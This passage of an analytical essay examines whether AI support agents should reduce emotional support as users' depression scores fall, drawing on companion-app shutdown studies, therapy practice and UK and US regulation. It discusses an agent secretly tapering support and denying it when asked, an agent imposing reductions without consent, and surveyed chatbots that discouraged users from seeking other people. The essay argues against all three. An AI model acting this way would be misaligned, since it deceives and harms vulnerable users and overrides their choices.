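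The third is the retired cook, who talks to the agent for company. Her score of 7 shows that she has few symptoms, but that isn't a good reason to reduce contact, because the PHQ-9 has no question about loneliness. If less contact made her depressed, her score would rise and the rule would restore her support. But it might only make her evenings feel longer and duller. Her score could then go from 7 to 9 without triggering the rule, and a developer would count the taper as a success.

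The fourth is the recently widowed man who scores 6 and talks to the agent every evening because the house is quiet. Grief can raise several of his PHQ-9 answers, but none of the questions is about missing someone. The simple rule would reduce his support at once. The cautious rule would leave his support unchanged for a while, but it doesn't specify how long a bereavement counts as recent. American diagnostic criteria for prolonged grief disorder require at least a year since the death, and the World Health Organization's require six months. Those periods are meant for diagnosis, not for deciding when a widower can do without company. If the cautious rule stopped excluding him after six months, his support could be reduced about a month later and again before the first anniversary of his wife's death.

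The fifth user is a student with borderline personality disorder, which often involves an intense fear of abandonment. Her mood can change within hours, but a questionnaire about the past two weeks mostly averages this out. After six calm weeks, she qualifies for a taper. The agent tells her that she is doing well, so it will write less often, which she may take as rejection. If she then gets worse and the agent resumes more frequent contact, she learns that she gets more support by being ill. NICE's guideline on borderline personality disorder advises clinicians to expect strong reactions when treatment ends or changes, discuss the change carefully beforehand, make it in phases, and ensure that the person can still get help in a crisis. The cautious rule reduces support in phases but does not require the prior discussion or access to crisis help.

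The last is a man with no friends nearby, no therapist and no money for one. He also scores 7. Halving the agent's contact would remove half of all his support, but a smaller share for someone who also has a therapist and a sister to ring. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16.3% of respondents said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of those people had thought about suicide in the past year. By these figures, AI was the only support for about 22% of the respondents with suicidal thoughts and 10% of the others. The survey can't show whether these people used AI in place of other support or because they had none, but either way they would have no other support in place when the agent reduced contact.

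Several of these people would need an exclusion based on something other than a symptom score. It is easy to ask about the librarian's history and whether the man has anyone else to talk to. The carer is harder to screen, because she may give the same answer to any question she recognises as a test for suicide risk.

### What happened when companies changed their companions

The best-documented case is Replika, a companion chatbot. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The developer then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. The chatbot remained available, but it told users to change the subject when they tried to be intimate. In late March the developer let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

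De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit from that January and February. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 out of 3,072 before the change (0.13%) to 63 out of 9,721 afterwards (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60 of them the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

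These numbers show real distress, but they don't measure how common it was. Posts per day quadrupled after the change, and people who were upset had more reason to post. Even then, more than 99% of posts didn't mention mental health.

Jaime Banks of Syracuse University collected written accounts from 58 users around the time that Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely. Many described the closure as a death, literal or metaphorical, and tried to recreate their companion on another service. According to Syracuse University, a few were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. The maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, shut down after a funding round collapsed. Researchers found that families had to cope with both the child's distress and the technical work of keeping the robot running.

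The removal of GPT-4o is a closer match for a general-purpose agent reducing support. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made over nine days under a hashtag protesting the removal. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users objected more to having no say than to the new model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

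OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model after an earlier removal because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. By the time it was retired, only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some of them were building substitutes, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

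If an agent reduces support for a user who doesn't want less, he can open another app the same evening. That app may have weaker safeguards and will have no record that his support was just reduced. If the first agent's developer checks only its own records, the taper will appear to have worked.

Many users felt they had lost something when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 was more capable and ChatGPT was as easy to reach as before. Wu (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026) studied 61,846 posts about GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that users don't necessarily see a technical successor as a replacement. An agent that tapered support by becoming cooler or less familiar could therefore cause distress without reducing the number of conversations. How people think of the agent matters too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes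 a comparison of reactions at Replika and OpenAI, in which people who saw the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health.

### Measuring the harm across many changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern across platforms. The researchers compiled 30 changes that had disrupted people's relationships with an AI, and analysed the 19 that had enough Reddit data. The data included about 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software classified each post and comment for signs of distress, and the researchers used three unaffected forums to adjust for wider trends.

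They also rated whether each change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, and whether the company gave users practical help with the transition. Such help could be a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version or a farewell conversation. The table gives the immediate rise in the odds that a post showed each kind of distress. A dash means the researchers' checks did not support an effect.

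| Type of distress | Average change | Extra rise if the change restricted the relationship | Extra rise if users got no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |

An 11.5% rise in odds is small in absolute terms. If 2% of posts showed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The extra 45.6% is more clearly above zero (10% to 91%). Software that looks for suicidal language may also misclassify posts in which people write that a company is killing their companion.

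Where users got no help, the odds of loneliness were initially 49.2% higher, then fell by about 3.8% a day relative to the earlier trend. By the model's estimate, the increase would have disappeared after roughly ten days. People may have adjusted, or the loneliest may have stopped posting. Two weeks is too short to show lasting harm.

Help with the transition seems to have mattered more than information alone. When a change was poorly communicated beforehand, the immediate reaction was not detectably different, but signs of depression then grew faster. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those most attached. This suggests that it is worthwhile for an agent to tell someone about a coming reduction, but not enough.

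### Abrupt loss and gradual reduction

None of this is direct evidence about tapering, because the companies changed the service for everyone at once, usually for legal or commercial reasons, and mostly in one step. The list by Do and colleagues includes only changes where users lost access or reacted badly in public, so it leaves out changes that nobody minded.

Character.AI came closest to a taper when, in late 2025, it limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and later removed their open-ended chats. Do and colleagues placed this among seven changes that restricted how much people could interact or how much of their history they could keep, but did not estimate the effect of those changes separately. There seems to be no published study of what happens when an agent gradually reduces support for one person because they have improved.

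A taper would probably cause less grief than these events did, because the user keeps the same agent, the change is small, and she can reverse it. But it could hurt more in one respect, because someone whose own agent withdraws may conclude that she talked too much or bored it. Replika's users could blame the company and complain to thousands of others affected.

The evidence is mixed on whether being able to reverse a change helps users. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested. After the cold update, people expected to mourn less if they could restore the old version (39.0 against 50.6 on a 100-point scale). But when the companion was unchanged, the option to restore the old version raised expected mourning from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden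 change. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while people who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the person knows how to reverse the change. A button that restores the old level of support leaves little to work out, but a student facing a hidden score threshold might experiment with moods and phrases to bring the agent back.

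Research on endings in psychotherapy is limited and mostly concerns endings that went wrong. Sarah Knox and colleagues interviewed 12 former clients about how their therapy had ended. The good endings had usually been planned and discussed, while the bad ones tended to be abrupt and to follow a breakdown in the relationship with the therapist. This fits the experience of companion users, but in both settings a poor relationship or a sudden change could explain the harm just as well as the loss of support.

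Mike Crawford and colleagues surveyed 14,587 people who were receiving or had recently received psychological treatment in England and Wales, and about one in twenty reported lasting bad effects. The survey did not separately measure the bad effects of ending treatment, so it can't provide a rate of harmful endings. It does show that a service can harm a minority while helping most people, which average scores would hide.

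### When continuing does the harm

An agent can also harm someone by continuing its support. A man with social anxiety might rehearse conversations with it every night for a year and never have a real one. He keeps coming back because each rehearsal calms him, but he doesn't find out that people are mostly kind. Treatment for social anxiety works partly by getting people into the situations they avoid, and rehearsing with the agent has become a comfortable way for him to keep avoiding them.

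He would probably resist a taper, but that would be poor evidence that he needed the agent, because people who are avoiding something generally dislike being asked to stop. They may also overestimate how bad the change will be, as people often do when they predict their own feelings. A good therapist wouldn't drop the subject just because he objected.

Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that someone who takes every worry to a chatbot to avoid burdening others may have fewer chances to discover that a friend would have been glad to listen. They cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help, though the experiments did not involve people in a crisis or in unsafe relationships.

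*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint among the features that could do harm, along with the risk that a company withdraws the product. A friendship changes when someone moves away or has a child, while an agent can continue unchanged for decades. This is a hypothesis, but a study that Do and colleagues cite provides some indirect evidence. People who used AI companions later expressed more distress online in several ways, although users also described real benefits in interviews.

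People with suicidal thoughts could be harmed most by either mistake. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 51.5% of respondents reported having such thoughts in the past year. They reported about the same benefits from chatbots as other respondents, but more reliance, more attachment and more bad experiences. The difference in reliance was about half a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen respondent with suicidal thoughts would report more reliance than one without them about 63% of the time.

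Respondents also reported whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Overall, 54.0% reported at least one of these. The figure was 66.7% among those with active suicidal thoughts and 90.5% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

People who used AI more often for emotional support were no more likely to report these behaviours (r = 0.07), which weakens the case for cutting back. Fewer conversations might not mean less harm, so a developer would do better to fix the replies. Acting like a therapist, promising confidentiality, and encouraging the user to keep talking were associated with greater reliance. An agent could stop all three immediately without becoming less available to anyone.

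Encouraging users to contact other people also looks more promising than withdrawing support. Respondents whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support were not detectably associated with contacting a professional. People with suicidal thoughts were also less keen than others for a chatbot to respond to a disclosure with crisis resources or a handover to a human. A chatbot might help the carer more by asking who could sit with her husband for an afternoon than by giving her a helpline number she has already seen.

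All of this comes from a single survey that asked members of an online research panel to recall the past year. People who were already more unwell may have received worse replies, noticed them more or remembered them better. The survey gives good reasons to worry about this group, but a developer can't use it to determine whether anyone in the group would be safer with less support.

### Letting the person set the level

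Stepped Care 2.0, which the psychologist Peter Cornish developed at Memorial University of Newfoundland, gives clients much more control than the English model. They choose with a practitioner from a range that includes self-help, peer support, single sessions and specialist care, and can use several at once. The choice depends on their readiness and preferences as well as their symptoms. Clients don't have to start on the lowest step, or fail there before they can have more intensive care.

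The model began in university counselling, and the province of Newfoundland and Labrador then introduced it in public services with the Mental Health Commission of Canada. Evaluations have mostly covered waiting times, satisfaction and how staff adapted, with encouraging results. But offering single sessions on demand could shorten waits regardless of who chooses the step. The evaluations don't show whether people who decide for themselves when to reduce their support stay well for longer than people who follow a score.

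If an agent used this model, it would work well for the cook, who could keep her evenings. It would help the man with social anxiety less, because he would choose to keep rehearsing. He needs someone to suggest a harder step, even if he can refuse it.

In patient-initiated follow-up, a hospital stops booking routine appointments and the patient asks for one when she needs it. Sarah Hewlett and colleagues tested this in Bristol with 209 people who had rheumatoid arthritis. Over six years, patients who could request appointments had 38% fewer than those who kept their regular reviews, and their health was no worse.

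Arthritis is a favourable case for letting patients decide when to make contact, because a painful, swollen joint gives them an obvious reason to ring. Depression can leave someone without the energy to ask for help and make her believe she doesn't deserve it. People who worry about being a burden may be especially slow to contact a clinic. An agent has an advantage here, since people use one in large part to avoid that worry. Even so, an agent that never wrote first would miss anyone who had stopped opening the app. It would be safer for the agent to let the user start most conversations but still send a short check-in every fortnight or so.

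The third alternative is maintenance, which means continuing at a low level with no plan to stop. Ellen Frank and colleagues in Pittsburgh used interpersonal psychotherapy to treat 233 women with recurrent depression. They then randomly assigned the women who recovered to weekly, fortnightly or monthly sessions for two years. Depression returned about equally often at all three frequencies.

This trial is some of the best evidence that less frequent support can be enough for people like the librarian, and it weakens the argument that she needs her agent every day. But every woman in the trial kept a therapist and had a next appointment, so the result supports spacing out contact, not ending it. For the librarian, that might mean a weekly conversation all year, with an agreement in September to talk more often from October. The student might benefit from the same arrangement because it doesn't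 make the relationship depend on her being unwell.

### Evidence for keeping support as it is

Several kinds of evidence should count strongly for sustaining support, whatever the PHQ-9 score.

The most direct evidence is what happened the last time the person had less support. Most long-term users will have had a few unplanned breaks, such as a broken phone, a week away or an outage. If the cook slept badly and stopped cooking during two separate outages, that is stronger evidence of her needs than a year of low scores. A break she chose because her niece was staying is much weaker evidence, since the niece may have been the reason she was fine.

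Repeated depression, an earlier suicide attempt or a relapse after previous treatment ended should each outweigh a good month when deciding whether to reduce support. So should a hard period the person can see coming, such as a court date or the first Christmas alone. The agent can also take account of what people mention in passing. If a carer once wrote at 3am that her husband would be better off in a home and she would be better off dead, the agent shouldn't disregard that because she scores zero on the next questionnaire.

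The person's purpose also matters. Someone who came for help with panic attacks and no longer has them has a reason to cut back, but someone who came for company still wants it. If the agent is a person's only support, it should continue until other support is in place. Two visits to a local group might count, but a list of groups doesn't.

Attachment and protest deserve less weight by themselves. Many people would be upset to lose a pub they liked, but that doesn't show that they would become ill without it or that it was bad for them. A user's description of what the conversations do for her is more informative, as is a failed attempt to cut down. One of the survey's test descriptions, partly drawn from Reddit posts, is of a person who deletes the app, becomes unsettled, reinstalls it, and is embarrassed by the hours spent on it. That person is asking for help to use it less, and an abrupt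 cut would repeat what has already failed.

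## Who may decide to reduce support

Before reducing support, someone has to weigh a low score against a history of relapse, a lonely evening or a failed attempt to cut down. NHS Talking Therapies never makes this decision on the score alone.

### How a clinic decides

When the teacher's PHQ-9 score falls to 8, her therapist discusses with a supervisor whether she still needs weekly CBT, and then talks it over with her. Her support does not change automatically. NHS England tells clinicians to make decisions about steps in consultation with a supervisor, and to let the patient's choice guide treatment. Its *Service standards* describe the scores as information for that discussion. The teacher sees the same scores as her therapist, and she can decline to fill in the questionnaires.

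Supervision is a substantial check on clinicians' decisions. Each clinician should have at least an hour a week alone with a supervisor, ideally one with two years' qualified experience of the treatment. Together they review the length and intensity of treatment as well as the scores. The supervisor should not be the clinician's line manager, which helps keep pressure to shorten the waiting list from influencing decisions about patients.

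The clinician also learns the patient's goals in the initial assessment, and can later use them to judge a reduction in support. NHS England does not allow even assistant psychologists to assess or treat anyone independently, though they may help a qualified clinician in a session.

### What an agent lacks on its own

An AI support agent that decided by itself when to taper support would be making a decision the programme forbids its own assistants to make. The agent could ask good questions about someone's history, but no clinician would have checked whether PTSD, for example, was causing the low mood.

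The AI agent also has no supervisor. A second AI model could review each proposed reduction and would probably catch some mistakes, but it might overlook the same things as the first, and the same company would control both.

The agent may have a fuller record of conversations than a therapist, with a year of them stored word for word. But unlike a therapist, it usually can't see medical notes, so it won't know about an overdose the user has never mentioned.

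Referral is also harder for an agent. If the teacher moves to guided self-help, the service remains responsible for her while she waits. An agent can help someone write a self-referral to Talking Therapies, but it will have no record of whether anyone replied unless the user mentions it.

A company could hire clinicians to review proposed reductions. Suppose a million users each qualified for a reduction every three months, and a clinician spent five minutes on each review. That would take about 333,000 hours a year, or roughly 210 full-time staff, which a large company could afford. But reading a transcript for five minutes isn't an assessment, and a clinician who reviews ninety proposals a day may end up approving nearly all of them.

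### How targets and revenue could bend a rule

NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* sets a target of 805,000 courses of treatment in 2026/27, with 51% of patients reliably recovering and 69% reliably improving. By 2028/29 the targets rise to 915,000 courses, 53% and 71%. Services are close to the improvement targets, with a rate that NHS England put at 68.6% in May 2026. They are further from the 2028/29 target for courses, which is 36% more than they completed in 2025/26. Delivering that many courses with the same total number of sessions would cut the average course from 8.6 sessions to about 6.3. The government is funding more staff to prevent this, but a service that can't recruit them will be tempted to finish courses sooner.

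The recovery target also favours discharge over stepping down, because it uses the patient's last score. Suppose the teacher's true level is 8 and her latest score is also 8. If her therapist discharges her today, the service records a reliable recovery. If she moves to guided self-help instead, she keeps filling in questionnaires, and each score has about a one-in-four chance of being 10 or more even if her true level stays at 8. If that happens at her last session, the service can't record a recovery. A manager who cared only about the target would therefore avoid lighter treatment.

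NHS England tells service leaders to guard against the harmful effects of a target-driven culture. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports that some therapists accuse NHS England of meeting its targets with misleading national data, which include hundreds of thousands of people who dropped out and got no follow-up. An agent's developer could make a similar mistake by counting users who stop replying as recovered.

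Companies can gain from either more use or less. A company that earns money from time spent in its app would prefer a step-down rule that rarely takes effect, while one that charges a flat price and pays for every reply would prefer a rule that often does, at least for its heaviest users.

Both companies could find a respectable rule that suits them. A user whose true PHQ-9 level is 9 will wait about 20 months on average for her first reduction if the rule requires three weekly scores in a row of 7 or less, but less than two weeks if it requires a single score below 10. The first company could say that it was being careful about residual symptoms, and the second that it was using the NHS cut-off.

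An outsider couldn't tell from the threshold alone whether the developer had chosen it for the user's sake. It would help if the developer published the rule before using it, and later published how many people relapsed and how many asked for their support back. The staff who set the threshold shouldn't have bonuses that depend on usage or computing costs, for much the same reason that a therapist's supervisor shouldn't be her line manager.

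### Agreeing to less support

A developer could get the user's agreement at the start, ask when the time comes, or reduce support without agreement because it believes the user would be better off.

Psychiatry has a precedent for agreement at the start, the Ulysses contract, in which a patient who is well consents to treatment that they expect to refuse when they become ill. The contract has authority because the patient was thinking more clearly when they signed it than when they later object. With a step-down rule, the person is usually less well when they agree than when they object. The cook might agree to a future taper when she scores 15 and object to it when she scores 7. Her later decision probably deserves more weight, if either does, because by then she is less depressed and knows what the conversations do for her. Her earlier agreement gives the agent a good reason to raise the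 subject, but not to overrule her.

Compulsive use can be an exception. If a man decides in the afternoon to stop chatting at midnight, then asks for another hour at 1am, his afternoon decision may better reflect what he wants. The agent could hold him to it, as long as he can change the limit the next day and always get help in an emergency.

For most users, offering to reduce support and letting them refuse seems better. The agent can explain what it has noticed, and the user can correct it. The main drawback is that the man who rehearses conversations instead of having them will probably say no. The agent can still suggest that he try one real conversation this week.

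An offer the person can refuse can also become pressure. An agent that asks every day will eventually get a yes from someone who is tired of the question or wants to please it. The wording matters too, because "Shall we try fewer messages?" and "Do you want me to stop checking on you?" could describe the same change and get different answers. To make a fair offer, the agent would give the scores behind it, say exactly what would change and how to reverse it, and treat silence as a refusal. After a refusal, the agent might wait three months before asking again.

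Good therapists sometimes end treatment when the patient would rather continue. They have assessed the patient, answer to a supervisor and a professional body, and often have someone else waiting for the appointment. The case for letting an AI agent impose a reduction rests on their example, but an agent has none of these grounds, and the evidence that heavy use causes harm is weak.

An agent can still decline to do something harmful. If someone asks for the tenth time that evening whether a headache means cancer, the agent can explain why it won't offer more reassurance and suggest another way to handle the worry. This changes one kind of reply, and the person can still talk to the agent.

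### Tapering in secret

A developer might prefer not to tell users that the agent is reducing support. The agent could start conversations less often, shorten its replies and end conversations sooner, so gradually that nobody noticed.

There are arguments for reducing support without telling users. Users who don't know about a threshold can't adjust their answers to stay above it. Being told to expect less support may also make some users do worse, as may have happened in the small trial that encouraged people to stop antidepressants. ANTLER's participants didn't know whether their capsules still contained the drug.

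But ANTLER's participants had agreed not to be told. A developer could get similar consent by telling users that they may start getting half as many unprompted messages at some point in the next six months, without giving the date. That would keep most of the benefit of secrecy without deceiving anyone.

Without such consent, an agent can't keep a taper secret and stay honest when a user asks about it. Suppose the cook asks, "Are you writing to me less because of my scores?" A truthful answer reveals the taper, and if the agent denies the change or avoids the question, it deceives her about a decision based on her health. Answering truthfully when asked wouldn't fully solve the problem, because most users would never think to ask.

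If the reduction is kept secret, she also can't refuse it, ask for the old level back or arrange to see more of her niece. If she feels worse, she may blame herself, and she won't be able to tell a doctor what changed. A step-down rule depends on users reporting when a reduction has gone badly, so hiding the reduction removes one of the rule's main safeguards.

A planned reduction in support for a particular person calls for disclosure, especially if it is based on that person's symptoms. Making such a reduction secretly would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published rules, which warn against a model privately deciding what someone really wants. Developers don't have to announce every small variation, such as shorter replies after an update for reasons unrelated to any user's health.

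### When the agent is a medical device in the UK

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last revised in July 2026, software is generally a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more than store information, pass it on or do simple calculations.

A product that monitors or treats symptoms severe enough to diagnose has a medical purpose, even if its maker labels it "for wellbeing". If the product includes the PHQ-9 and people can keep using it whatever they score, the MHRA treats that as a sign that it is meant for people with clinical symptoms. An agent that tapers support by PHQ-9 score fits this description because it keeps supporting people while their scores are high. Its maker might weaken the case for regulation by turning away everyone who scored 10 or more,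 but that would remove support from the people who most need it.

The second test depends on how the software works:

| Function | How the MHRA classes it |
|---|---|
| A fixed PHQ-9 form with a total the user can check | Low functionality |
| A graph of fortnightly PHQ-9 scores | Low functionality |
| The same graph with automatic flags for unusually high scores | High functionality |
| An AI coach, companion or therapist | High functionality |

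A rule such as "three fortnightly scores of 7 or less" might count as low functionality on its own if its maker had shown in user studies that people could spot a wrong result without a calculator, but the AI conversation would not. An agent that combined the two for people with depression would therefore almost certainly be a medical device.

An agent's risk class determines how strictly the law treats it. Makers can certify Class I devices themselves, but an independent approved body has to check devices in Class IIa or above. Diagnosis can put software in Class IIa or above, and in a product for the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. An agent that told the nurse she no longer had depression might therefore need outside approval, while one that only offered her fewer messages might not.

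The rules leave a gap because a general-purpose assistant that makes no health claims and never uses the PHQ-9 may not count as a medical device. Its maker could limit heavy users based on their message counts, without the checks that would apply to a company that measured their symptoms first. The MHRA advises the public that unregulated wellbeing products aren't necessarily unsafe but may not have gone through the same checks as regulated ones. People can report harm or distress from a regulated product through the Yellow Card scheme. Someone who relapsed after such a product tapered its support could report it if she knew that the agent had reduced its support.

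The MHRA is still working out how to evaluate such products. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a joint programme with NICE on 23 November, in which regulators and developers will explore what evidence AI mental health tools need. The programme will take up to five organisations, according to AboutPharma's *Intelligenza artificiale e salute mentale*. Joining could help a developer learn how to show that a step-down rule is safe, but wouldn't exempt a product from current law.

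Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA has also accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The recommendations don't change the law immediately, but they point towards closer monitoring of products in use. Such monitoring would suit a step-down rule, since many relapses happen months after support is reduced.

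### Federal and state rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. The discussion paper sets no requirements, but *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) quotes an FDA official who says the aim is formal guidance.

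The FDA is considering whether to judge a device's risk by how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the device acts. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of low independence and prescribing medication as an example of high independence. Showing the plumber his PHQ-9 score would be near the low end. Reducing his support without asking him would be much closer to the high end. Telling him to consult his doctor might not change that, because the FDA also questions whether such disclaimers make a device less directive.

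Makers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This matters for an agent that estimates symptoms from conversation, because replacing the model can suddenly move a user's score across a threshold.

The FDA held an advisory meeting on generative AI for mental health in November 2025. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that the hazards raised there included missed suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to an AI. Talking less during a taper might loosen an unhealthy attachment, but it would also give the agent fewer chances to notice that someone was suicidal.

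Several states passed their own laws in 2025. Illinois regulates therapy, while New York and California regulate AI companions:

| State | Main provisions | Effect on an agent that tapers by score |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their mental states | If its support counts as therapy, the agent can't provide it. A licensed clinic couldn't let the agent set the level of support or estimate symptoms from chat |
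| New York | Companion services must try to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI | It may taper, but must still respond to suicidal thoughts whatever the user's last score |
| California | Companion services must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, remind users they know to be children to take breaks, and report crisis referrals each year from July 2027 | It may taper, but fewer conversations could reduce the number of reported referrals without making anyone safer |

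The Illinois law comes closest to the NHS position that a qualified person should decide, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that doesn't present itself as therapy, even if a user talks to it about her depression every night. The laws in New York and California deal mainly with crises and with reminders during use, so they leave developers largely free to decide when to reduce support for an adult who seems well.

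These state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to broadly override state regulation of AI, according to National Law Review. It is unclear whether an override would cover the Illinois law, which partly regulates who may practise therapy.
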